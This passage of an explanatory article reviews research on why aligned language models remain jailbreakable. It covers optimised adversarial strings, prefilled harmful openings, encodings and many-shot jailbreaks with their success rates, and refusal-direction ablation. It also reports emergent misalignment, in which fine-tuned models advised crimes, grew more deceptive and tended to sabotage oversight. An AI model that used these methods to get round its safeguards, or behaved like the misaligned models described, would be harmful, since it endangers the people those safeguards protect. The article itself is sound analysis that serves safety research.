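| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
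| Claude Instant 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

These figures are out of date, since attacks on current models take far more work. The figures for PaLM 2, a Google model, aren't comparable with the rest, because the researchers sampled eight replies to each request and counted a success if any of them complied. If every reply had a 5.5% chance of complying, at least one of the eight would comply about 36% of the time.

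The attacks succeeded less often on newer models. Zou and colleagues noted that this counts somewhat against the view that attacks will always win, but warned against reading too much into it. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT conversations, so it resembled GPT-3.5 more than Claude, and attacks tend to transfer best between a model and its imitators. Claude's chat website also appeared to filter some requests before they reached the model. The researchers got Claude 2 to comply in some cases when they added a preliminary exchange by hand. The strings tested on Claude 2 were in effect a fixed list of attacks designed for other models, which is easier to withstand than an adaptive attack.

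Carlini and colleagues had therefore been right that the weakness existed. Their conjecture could have been proved wrong, because it specifically concerned attacks on aligned models that used text alone and were found by automatic search. Two of them, Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, also helped to demonstrate the weakness by co-authoring the revised version of the July paper.

The conjecture did not predict how often such attacks would succeed. The same strings worked on 2% of requests to one model and 87% of requests to another. Zou and colleagues called the transfer to other models surprising, although researchers had known about transfer between image classifiers for a decade.

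No one could have written down the strings in advance, either. Some contained fragments that make sense in hindsight, such as garbled instructions about how to start the reply, but others had little recognisable meaning. The researchers found them only by running the search, so a developer in June 2023 could have known that such strings probably existed, but not which ones to block.

### Two proposed causes

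Earlier in July, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, had proposed two reasons why jailbreaks work. One, which they called competing objectives, is that developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can make these goals conflict. For example, the attacker can add harmless-looking instructions about the form of the reply that leave little room for a refusal. The model has learned to follow harmless instructions, and once a reply has begun in an agreeable tone, a refusal is unlikely to follow.

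Their other cause, mismatched generalisation, is that alignment training covers far fewer kinds of text than pretraining. A large model may learn from internet text to read a common computer encoding. If alignment training contains no dangerous requests in that encoding, the model can understand such a request without having learned to refuse it.

Wei and colleagues used both ideas to design attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They started from 32 harmful requests based on the two companies' red-teaming. When asked directly, GPT-4 complied with one and Claude with none. The most effective combination of techniques succeeded on 94% of the requests to GPT-4 and 81% of those to Claude. On 317 further requests, which the researchers had not seen while designing the attacks, it succeeded on 93% with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude. For each of the original 32 requests, at least one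 of 28 methods worked on each model.

OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. Yet when Wei and colleagues counted a model as failing on a request if any attack method worked, both models failed on all 32 requests. GPT-4's large improvement in the average case did not extend to this approximation of the worst case.

### What the two causes predict

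The theory of competing objectives can explain almost any successful jailbreak after the event as a case where helpfulness outweighed safety, but it can also explain a refusal as the reverse. Predicting the result would require knowing the strength of each tendency for the particular input, and the theory gives no way to calculate that.

The theory does predict that removing the conflict from an attack should weaken it. When Wei and colleagues replaced the agreeable opening in one attack with a neutral greeting, its success rate on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6%, or from seven of 32 requests to two. When they reversed another attack's rules about the form of the reply, its success rate fell from 25% to zero. Claude never complied with either version of the first attack, so the theory did not predict which model would be vulnerable to it.

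The theory also implies that larger models won't solve the problem. Training penalizes a model of any size for drifting from the earlier model, so the trade-off between safety and the older goals remains part of the objective. Jailbreaks have persisted through three years of larger models, which is consistent with the theory but also with many others.

Mismatched generalisation allows a more specific prediction, that a new gap should open whenever a model gains an ability that alignment training does not cover. Wei and colleagues found such a gap in OpenAI's GPT-4 that the weaker GPT-3.5 did not have. GPT-3.5 could not read requests in a common encoding, and 91% of its replies were too confused to classify. GPT-4 could read them, and it complied with 34%. They suggested that the next generation of models might follow instructions in a simple letter cipher that GPT-4 could not reliably read,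 which would open another gap.

A tester can use this to decide where to look, but an outsider who cannot see the alignment data doesn't know which gaps it already covers. Developers can also read the prediction and train against it. Claude v1.3 apparently had such training against harmful role play, and every role-play attack failed on it, including one that succeeded on 75% of the requests to GPT-4. But Claude also refused a harmless request presented as role play, a false positive similar to the one about Linux processes. Other kinds of attack still worked on Claude, just as they did on KataGo after a rule stopped it from passing too early.

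Neither cause was enough to predict the gibberish strings that Zou and colleagues found later that month. Mismatched generalisation explains why a model might not have learned to refuse a request followed by gibberish, but not why particular gibberish should make it agree. Competing objectives explains why an attacker would try to make the model begin its reply by agreeing, an approach Zou and colleagues took partly from Wei and colleagues' paper. Wei and colleagues still listed as an open question whether access to a model's weights would lead to stronger jailbreaks.

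Because the companies kept their models private, Wei and colleagues claimed only "indirect confirmation" of the two causes. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described them as a prominent hypothesis and the specific reasons for the failures as insufficiently understood. Researchers continue to use them. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), for example, starts from the hypothesis that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed in combination, because the combination lies further outside its safety training. Combinations were also the most effective attacks in 2023. Their number grows rapidly with the number of simple techniques, so training against each combination is impractical.

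### Learning from the prompt

In *The Alignment Problem in Context*, the philosopher Raphaël Millière (2023) traced the vulnerability to in-context learning, the ability that makes language models so adaptable. A model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. For example, if a prompt contains a few English sentences with their French translations, followed by one more English sentence, the model will translate that sentence into French.

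Millière's argument rests on studies suggesting that a model processes examples in a prompt in a way that resembles training on them. The effect would then be like extra training that wears off when the conversation ends. Actual training on as few as 100 harmful questions and answers can undo a model's refusals, so harmful examples in a prompt should be able to do the same. Other researchers had already found that a few demonstrations were enough to do this.

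Millière predicted from this account that longer context windows would give attackers more room for examples, and that better alignment would only mean that they needed longer prompts. The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, and in late 2023 it was 32,000 tokens for GPT-4 and 100,000 for Claude 2. In 2024 Cem Anil and colleagues at Anthropic described many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that relies on many demonstrations in the prompt. Millière had identified the general form of this attack some months earlier, though the successful attacks demonstrated in 2023 had given him a strong hint.

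His account is weaker for jailbreaks that contain no examples, such as those set in a fictional scenario. He hypothesizes that their wording may call up a type of speaker the model learned to imitate in pretraining. Much of the formal evidence that in-context learning resembles training comes from toy models. He also argues that helpfulness and honesty can conflict with harmlessness, but like Wei's competing objectives, this doesn't show which norm the model will follow in a given case.

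Millière concludes that developers face a basic trade-off and cannot reliably remove the vulnerability without making models less useful. That may be true of the two safeguards he examined, alignment training and standing instructions in the prompt. It doesn't obviously extend to a safeguard classifier, which can block a harmful reply without impairing the model's ability to learn from context. Showing that a trade-off exists also doesn't establish how large it is, and a developer might accept a small loss of usefulness for a large gain in robustness.

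### What a jailbroken model can still do

The attacks of 2023 showed that models would comply with harmful requests, but not that their answers were good. Wei and colleagues counted any reply that addressed the harmful request as a success, and remarked only that the answers often seemed accurate. An elaborate jailbreak may succeed but do little harm if it also makes the model less capable, a loss researchers call the jailbreak tax. Kristina Nikolić and colleagues found in 2025 that this loss ranged from almost nothing to more than 90%, depending on the attack. It was very small for both many-shot jailbreaks and extra training, which fits Millière's comparison between them.

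At Anthropic, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured the tax on five Claude models. They applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which disguise the request with a cipher, to five sets of harmless multiple-choice questions about biology and other sciences. For each jailbreak they calculated the share of the model's normal accuracy that it lost:

$$\text{loss}=1-\frac{\text{accuracy with the jailbreak}}{\text{accuracy without it}}$$

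Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost 33.1% on average. Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost 7.7% when it could reason at length before answering. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Haiku's accuracy dropped from 64.6% to 39.1%, and Opus's from 92.4% to 87.3%. On all five sets, jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored higher on average than Sonnet 4.5, a mid-range model, without a jailbreak.

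Part of the reason is that stronger models are better at reading disguised text. Opus 4.5 decoded several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. This supports half of Wei and colleagues' 2023 forecast, that attackers could use more kinds of text as models became more capable. It does not test the other half, that refusals would not keep up, because the questions were harmless and the models had no reason to refuse them. Most of the 28 jailbreaks also fail against Anthropic's current safeguard classifiers. One that gets past them, an automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that it misleads the classifier but leaves the question unchanged, so the model can still answer it.

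Accuracy fell more on tasks that need more reasoning. Across the models, it fell by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond but by 12.0% on a set that mostly tests recall. On questions about planning DNA cloning experiments, even Opus 4.6's accuracy dropped from 97.0% to 73.2%. In a preliminary trial in which a version of Opus 4.6 used tools to work through open-ended biology tasks, nine jailbreaks reduced its score by 40% on average. The researchers had adapted these jailbreaks only roughly to the longer tasks, and a skilled attacker's jailbreaks might reduce the score less.

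The study tested only one company's models, and harmless questions may be an imperfect substitute for dangerous ones. But Anthropic has little reason to exaggerate how useful its jailbroken models remain to attackers, and the trend held for nearly every jailbreak. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on a jailbreak tax in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use) unless they have measured it for the particular model, jailbreak and task.

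## Why refusal training leaves harmful behaviour in the model

A jailbroken model can answer well only if alignment training has left the relevant knowledge in its weights. Alignment training usually leaves it there, partly because developers subtract a penalty from the model's score when the model drifts from the version they started with.

### A penalty for leaving the starting model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the aim of this training as

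$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}}\big)$$

where π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the trained model gives reply *y* to prompt *x*, and π<sub>start</sub> is the same for the starting model, normally the version that has learned by imitation. The first term is the average score of the model's replies. The second is the penalty, in which the KL divergence measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones:

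$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}}\big)=\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y|x)}$$

The developer chooses β, the price of moving. One set of probabilities achieves the maximum exactly:

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{start}}(y|x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The new probability of a reply is proportional to its old probability times an exponential of its score, and *Z*(*x*) is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to one.

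The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a version of it. Solving the last equation for the score gives *r* = β log(π\*/π<sub>start</sub>) + β log *Z*. Putting this into the objective makes π<sub>start</sub> cancel and leaves

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)$$

Training cannot change *Z*. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree, so the objective is highest when π equals π\*.

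Since an exponential is always greater than zero, every reply that the starting model could have written keeps some probability. Suppose the starting model gives a harmful reply to some request 1% of the time and refuses the other 99%. Refusals score 5 points more than harmful replies, and β is 1. Then

$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times e^{-5/1}=\frac{1}{99}\times 0.0067\approx\frac{1}{14{,}700}$$

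A model that received this request a million times would give about 68 harmful replies. Halving β or doubling the gap in scores would lower the odds to about 1 in 2.2 million, but no finite gap brings the odds to zero. A very small β also weakens the penalty that keeps the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers, as Rafailov and colleagues explain.

How often the model complies after training also depends heavily on the starting model. Suppose an attacker rewords the request so that the starting model would comply 99% of the time instead of 1%, and the gap in scores stays at 5 points. The odds of compliance after training are then 99 × 0.0067, or about two to three, so the model complies about 40% of the time, even though training reduces the odds by the same factor as before. The gap may also shrink, because the reward model learned from typical prompts and may score responses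 to an unusual one inaccurately.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a belief update in which the starting model supplies the prior probabilities and the score acts as evidence. Evidence of finite strength can make a hypothesis very unlikely but cannot rule it out.

Real training only approximates this target, because developers stop before reaching it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping early. These networks give every token some probability whatever their training, so a probability above zero is not remarkable in itself. A program that always takes the most likely token will never write a reply with odds of 1 in 14,700. It is more useful to know that this kind of training divides the odds of harmful behaviour by some factor, and that an input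 that multiplies them by a similar factor can undo the effect.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

The formula describes whole replies, but the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training can make a harmful reply very unlikely by reducing only the probability of its first token. The model will then almost never begin a harmful reply, but if something makes it begin one, it will continue as it would have without alignment training.

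Even perfectly optimised training could have this result. Suppose a reply has begun harmfully and every way of continuing it gets the same low score. The exponential factor is then the same for all of them, so it cancels, and the trained model continues exactly as the starting model would. The model will learn to switch to a refusal only if a late refusal scores higher than a completed harmful answer and training includes enough such cases.

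Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that refusal training rarely teaches a model to recover once it has begun a harmful reply. People who write example replies for training don't start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through a sentence. In reinforcement learning, the model is trained on its own replies, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it hardly ever produces the harmful openings from which it would need to recover.

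To see where training had changed the models, the researchers had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. At every token position in these answers, they measured the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of an aligned model and those of its base model. In both pairs they examined, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later on.

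The aligned Llama model began its replies to 96.1% of the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers started the base models' replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The base models had received no alignment training, so they had presumably learned from ordinary text that people who apologise and decline do not then give instructions.

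When the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, the aligned Llama model produced harmful content 42.1% of the time. With forty tokens, the rate was 57.0%. This helps explain why the strings that Zou and colleagues found in 2023 worked so well, since they searched only for strings that made the model begin its reply agreeably. It also explains why sampling many replies under unusual settings can produce a harmful one. Training barely changed how the model continues a reply that happens to start without the usual refusal.

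If shallow training causes these failures, deeper training should reduce them. Qi and colleagues gave the aligned Llama model further training on 256 harmful requests. The model had to refuse immediately half the time, and after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer the other half. To preserve its usefulness, they mixed in ordinary requests paired with the model's own earlier replies. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded before and after this further training.

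| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised strings, same 330 requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised strings, a second set of requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, same 330 requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, a third set of requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

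The model remained almost as useful. In a standard comparison, its replies beat those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

The extra training contained no optimised strings or unusual sampling settings, so the improvement against both is good evidence that shallowness contributed to those failures. But the strings still succeeded nearly one time in five, while supplied openings almost stopped working, so the strings probably exploit other weaknesses too. None of the attacks was designed to defeat the new training, and the image defences of 2018 show how much an adaptive attack can change success rates.

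A different training schedule can also make refusals deeper. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared training in stages with direct preference optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues' method, which needs no separate reward model. Across three models, staged training suppressed the tokens of unsafe replies about three times as strongly in total. Average suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens was 9.0 with staged training, up from 3.3 with direct preference optimisation. Shallow refusals therefore result partly from the training recipe, which a developer can change.

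A model that has started a harmful answer still carries an internal signal that the answer is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of replies and used a simple classifier to read the model's internal activity at those points. The activity differed between harmful and harmless replies, and the difference became clearer as the reply got longer. This signal had little effect on the tokens the model generated next.

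### One direction, or several

At each layer, a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activity at that point. A direction in this activity is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the list. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) compared the activity that harmful and harmless requests produced in 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights.

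In every model they tested, the researchers found one direction that controlled refusals. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but when the researchers suppressed activity along this direction, the models refused far fewer and gave harmful answers. When the researchers added activity along it, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to give the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". These results show more than a correlation, because the researchers changed the activity directly and the models' behaviour changed with it.

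Removing the direction hardly changed most other abilities. Llama 3 70B scored 79.8% on a broad test of knowledge without it, compared with 79.9% before. The models did somewhat worse on a test of truthfulness, whose questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss. Alignment training had evidently added a refusal mechanism that the researchers could disable while leaving the model's knowledge almost intact. We would expect this from the formula for preference training, since a model that forgot chemistry would incur the penalty on every harmless chemistry question.

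The mechanism may also partly explain how the gibberish strings work. In Qwen 1.8B, a small model, activity along the refusal direction was high for harmful requests and stayed high when the researchers added random text. When they added a string that worked as a jailbreak, the activity fell to about the level seen with harmless requests. The eight components that contribute most to the refusal direction normally draw mainly on the words of the request, but with the string present they drew mainly on the string. Arditi and colleagues tested only one string on one model, and they don't claim to have explained such strings in general.

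Some of their own results suggest that one direction isn't the whole mechanism. With that direction removed, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of 159 requests, but to only 22.6% when the prompt included the developer's standard safety instructions. For the 70-billion-weight version, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. The instructions must have influenced Llama's replies through something other than that direction. The Qwen models showed no such difference between prompts.

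Later work found that more than one direction controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found cones of such directions, with up to five dimensions, in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. Mixing the basic directions of a cone in any positive proportions gives another direction that controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) separated refusals into 11 kinds, such as refusing on safety grounds or because a request is unclear, and found a distinct direction for each. Yet strengthening any of these directions led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core that all the kinds share, with extra features that shape the style of each refusal.

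Refusing a request also appears to be separate from representing it as harmful. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, describes experiments in which Zhao and colleagues (2025) found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. Some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the model's activity still marked the request as harmful. This separation may also explain why two earlier findings seemed to conflict. Arditi and colleagues found that an adversarial string suppressed the refusal direction, whereas a 2023 study found that such strings barely changed the model's representation of harmfulness.

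The single-direction result therefore remains evidence that refusals can fail all at once, but it does not fully explain how they work. A developer who protected only that direction would leave others open to attack.

### Refusal-escape directions

Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, give a mathematical account of how a model can recognise that a request is harmful and still answer it. They start from earlier evidence that pretrained models can already recognise harmful requests, and that alignment training links this recognition to refusal. They ask whether anything else can influence the refusal.

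Suppose that a single number *s* determines what the model does, with positive values for answering and negative values for refusing, and that

$$s=-3h+0.5c$$

Here *h* is the network's estimate of how harmful the request is, and *c* measures something irrelevant, such as how formal the wording is. A harmful request with *h* = 1 and *c* = 0 gives *s* = −3, and the model refuses. Raising *c* to 8 gives *s* = +1, and the model answers, although *h* hasn't changed. In a perfectly aligned model, *c* would have no effect.

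Chen and colleagues call changes of this kind refusal-escape directions. A real network has no such simple formula, so they define the directions locally. Tokens enter the network as lists of numbers, and one can compute the gradient *g*(*X*), which shows how small changes to those numbers would move an input *X* towards an answer. Some of these changes would also alter the harmful meaning that the network registers. Removing that part of the gradient leaves the refusal-escape direction:

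$$R(X)=g(X)-P_{\text{harm}}\,g(X)$$

where *P*<sub>harm</sub> picks out the part that affects the harmful meaning. If *R* is zero throughout a region of harmful inputs, small changes there can affect the refusal only by changing the meaning. If it isn't zero, an attacker can in principle take many small steps along it until the model answers, without changing what the request means to the network.

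The paper then traces *R* backwards through the network and splits it exactly into contributions from each type of operation:

- Normalisation rescales the activity before each main step.
- Attention moves information between tokens.
- Feed-forward layers transform the activity of each token separately.
- Residual connections add the output of each step to what was there before.
- A "terminal source" arises at the end of the network, where the direction that decides between answering and refusing doesn't line up with the activity that represents harm.

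The split follows from the chain rule of calculus and holds whatever the model has learned. The claim that training can't simply remove *R* is more ambitious. Unless certain exact conditions hold, normalisation, the residual connections and the terminal source contribute almost everywhere. To remove *R*, the attention and feed-forward layers would have to cancel these contributions for every harmful input in the region while still producing good replies to harmless requests.

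If two analytic functions, which are a class of very smooth functions, agree throughout any small region, they agree everywhere on the connected region where both are defined. Exact cancellation on harmful inputs therefore also fixes what the attention and feed-forward layers do on nearby harmless inputs. If good replies to those harmless inputs require anything different, no setting of the weights can produce both the cancellation and the good replies. This is the trade-off between safety and usefulness that the paper derives.

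The theorem depends heavily on the requirement that *R* be eliminated exactly. Two analytic functions can be almost indistinguishable in one region and very different in another, so a network might reduce *R* to a harmless size without becoming noticeably less useful. Chen and colleagues accept that practical defences may not need exact elimination, and they don't prove that any real model meets the condition under which the conflict arises. Their result explains why exact elimination is unlikely, but not how much usefulness a model would lose by coming close to it.

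They also tested five open models with 4 to 14 billion weights. For each model and each of five known attacks, they collected 100 pairs of a harmful request that the model refused and a jailbreak version that it answered. They then moved gradually from the refused request to the jailbreak version in the space of input numbers, through points that correspond to no real text. In many cases the model's output became harmful within the first 5% of the path. The refusal-escape direction accounted for nearly all of the local movement towards answering, and the terminal source was the contribution that most consistently pointed that way.

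These measurements support the theory less strongly than they may appear to. The researchers had no independent measure of harmful meaning, so they used the gradient at the original request as a stand-in. This makes *R* zero at the original request by definition. It also means they removed only one direction from a gradient with many thousands of components, so most of the gradient would usually remain whatever caused the jailbreak. Chen and colleagues describe these choices as one possible way to apply the theory and call for more independent measures.

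### Knowledge beyond the reach of training

Lian, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Intrinsic Ethical Vulnerability of Aligned Large Language Models*, blame the limited range of inputs in alignment training. On their account, pretraining fills the model with knowledge that includes harmful material, and alignment training adds "safety regions" around the inputs it covers. Their central theorem resembles the formula for preference training, but it has two cases:

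$$P_{\text{aligned}}(y|x)\propto\begin{cases}P_{\text{pretrained}}(y|x)\,e^{A(x,y)-\gamma D(x,y)} & \text{if alignment training covers } x\\[4pt] P_{\text{pretrained}}(y|x)\,e^{-\gamma D(x,y)} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

*A* is the effect of alignment, and γ*D* is the penalty for departing from pretrained knowledge. For an input outside the covered region, *A* disappears and the model largely returns to its pretrained behaviour.

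One attack moves inputs away from the form they take in alignment training. According to an automatic judge, it succeeded on all 300 harmful requests for 19 of 23 open models with between 7 and 72 billion weights. One of the 19 was Llama 3.1 8B, which had complied with fewer than 20% of the requests under each of 15 earlier methods. Another was Zephyr 7B, which had no safety training and complied with 84.5% of the requests without any attack.

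The results show that the knowledge survives and that some inputs elicit it, but not that the boundary is as sharp as the theorem says. Every input passes through the same weights, so refusal training also changes the model's behaviour on inputs it doesn't cover, which is why models refuse dangerous requests that appear nowhere in their training data. The Llama 2 results also count against a sharp boundary. The attack succeeded on 98.7% of requests to the 7-billion-weight version but only 79.0% to the 70-billion-weight version, so in the larger model some of the effect of alignment carried over to the unfamiliar form. The mismatched generalisation that Wei and colleagues described in 2023 fits these figures better, because it requires only that refusals generalise less well than abilities.

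Much of the surviving "harmful" knowledge, such as chemistry or how locks work, is also useful in other answers, which makes it hard to isolate. Lian and colleagues propose designs that would separate harmful knowledge from the rest, but they have not built one.

Their account and that of Chen and colleagues imply different remedies. If the problem is gaps in what alignment training covers, a developer can reduce it by training on more kinds of input or by keeping dangerous material out of pretraining. But refusal-escape directions would remain even around requests that alignment training covers thoroughly, because they come from the way the network computes a refusal. Both explanations could be true of the same model, and neither paper tests one against the other.

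### From explanation to prediction

Together, these findings explain why a model can refuse almost every harmful request in testing and still give a competent harmful answer. Preference training makes harmful replies less likely but does not train the model to lose the knowledge behind them. Much of the reduction can come from changes to the probabilities of a reply's first few words. Refusal can also depend on internal activity that some inputs may suppress while leaving the request's meaning clear.

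Only the formula applies to models of any size, and it describes an idealised case. Qi and colleagues made their token-by-token measurements on two pairs of 7-billion-weight models from 2023 and 2024, and the experiments on refusal-escape directions used models with at most 14 billion weights. Arditi and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion weights, but warn that their findings may not hold for larger or proprietary models. This work requires access to a model's weights, so nobody outside the leading companies can repeat it on those companies' best models. A frontier model of 2026 may have much deeper refusals than Llama 2, and it usually has safeguard classifiers, which none of these accounts cover.

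All the accounts support the prediction that weaknesses will exist, though by 2024 few people doubted it. To calculate a failure rate from the formula, a developer would need to know, for each input, the starting model's probability of a harmful reply and the gap in scores. They would also need a way to correct for training that stopped short of its target. It would be easier to sample replies from the finished model and count the failures.

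The findings help somewhat in predicting what form a failure will take. Anyone who had compared Llama 2 with its base model token by token could have predicted that changing the first few words of a reply would often defeat the refusal. A developer would then have known what to train against, and that training worked. But neither these measurements nor the theory of competing objectives could have produced any of the optimised strings. Refusal-escape directions are also limited because they lie in a continuous space and may not lead to any actual text. Chen and colleagues have so far analysed only successful jailbreaks and leave a comparison with failed attempts to future work. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether their measurements would distinguish an input that will break a model from one that won't.

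## Narrow fine-tuning that changes behaviour broadly

In the cases so far, someone chose an input that made a model fail while its weights stayed the same. Fine-tuning changes a finished model's weights by training it further on a smaller set of examples. Developers and their customers use it to adapt a model to a particular job. It can change the elicitation probability of a harmful reply for every input, including ordinary questions from people who don't want a harmful reply.

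In *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each paired with a reply containing insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. This spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task to unrelated subjects is called emergent misalignment.

### From insecure code to bad advice

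At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect and tested how far it extends. They used 44 questions from the original study, including requests for advice, such as ten ideas for making money quickly, and for opinions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A separate copy of GPT-4o graded answers as misaligned if they showed an intent to harm or control people, or encouraged illegal or unethical acts. A wish for more power did not count by itself. For each model they called misaligned, the researchers also read answers with high misalignment scores to confirm that most were in fact misaligned.

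They then had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each question it wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any of these fields made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked how to make money quickly. Fine-tuning on correct answers did not cause broad misalignment, which rules out the subject matter and fine-tuning itself as causes.

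Subtly wrong answers, which are harder to catch by skimming the data, caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. Part of the difference may come from the grading, because models trained on obvious errors more often gave absurd answers, which the grader excluded as incoherent.

Broad misalignment can also arise without written examples of bad answers. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, by rewarding it for wrong answers. The model became broadly misaligned in many of the fields they tried, even though a reward score carries much less information than a written reply. The researchers infer that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

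More realistic training had weaker effects. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Fine-tuning on text written by people caused broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

### Why a model may learn the broader lesson

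Betley's 6,000 examples leave open what the model should learn from them. A model that writes insecure code and otherwise behaves well fits them, and so does a model that has become malicious in general. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, whose position paper appeared in the same month, give a mathematical reason to expect the simpler of two such solutions. It comes from Bayesian inference, which assigns each setting of the weights a probability in light of the data. After *n* examples, the probability of the settings around a solution *u* is roughly

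$$P(u)\;\propto\; e^{-n\,L(u)}\;n^{-\lambda(u)}$$

where *L*(*u*) is the solution's average error on the examples and λ(*u*) measures its complexity. If a broad solution and a narrow one fit the examples equally well, the errors cancel:

$$\frac{P(\text{broad})}{P(\text{narrow})}\approx n^{\,\lambda(\text{narrow})-\lambda(\text{broad})}$$

With 6,000 examples and a difference in complexity of only 0.5, the broad solution is about 77 times as probable as the narrow one. A simpler solution can be more probable even when it fits slightly worse, if the number of examples, *n*, is small enough.

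The formula describes an idealised learner, which the training that companies use only resembles. Applying the formula to insecure code also means assuming that general malice is simpler for GPT-4o than malice confined to code. This makes sense if pretraining has already given the model a malicious character that fine-tuning only has to make more prominent, even though a written rule about code alone sounds shorter than a description of that character.

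Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues therefore anticipated the general kind of failure when they warned that many sets of training data could lead to simplistic and dangerous solutions. Their argument didn't imply that insecure code would be one of those sets, or that the resulting model's answers would include advice to rob banks.

### Evidence for a misaligned persona

Wang and colleagues looked for this character in GPT-4o's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activity down into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the activity, much like the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found. The search had four steps:

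1. Train the autoencoder on GPT-4o's activity as it reads some of its pretraining text. This gave 2.1 million features.
2. Compare the model before and after fine-tuning on wrong answers, and keep the 1,000 features whose activity on the test questions rose most.
3. Strengthen each of these features in the original model to see whether it becomes misaligned, and weaken the most effective ones in the fine-tuned models to see whether they recover.
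4. Look at the texts that activate those features most strongly.

Several of the ten features that stood out corresponded to misaligned characters. The researchers called the most influential one the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. It was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined. In their written reasoning, some of the reasoning models referred to such characters, including a "bad boy" persona and "AntiGPT".

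Researchers outside OpenAI have since found similar features in four models with openly available weights. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, report that fine-tuning on bad data strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation and weakened features for safety and for being an assistant. Strengthening a single feature in an aligned model produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and the reverse change returned misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

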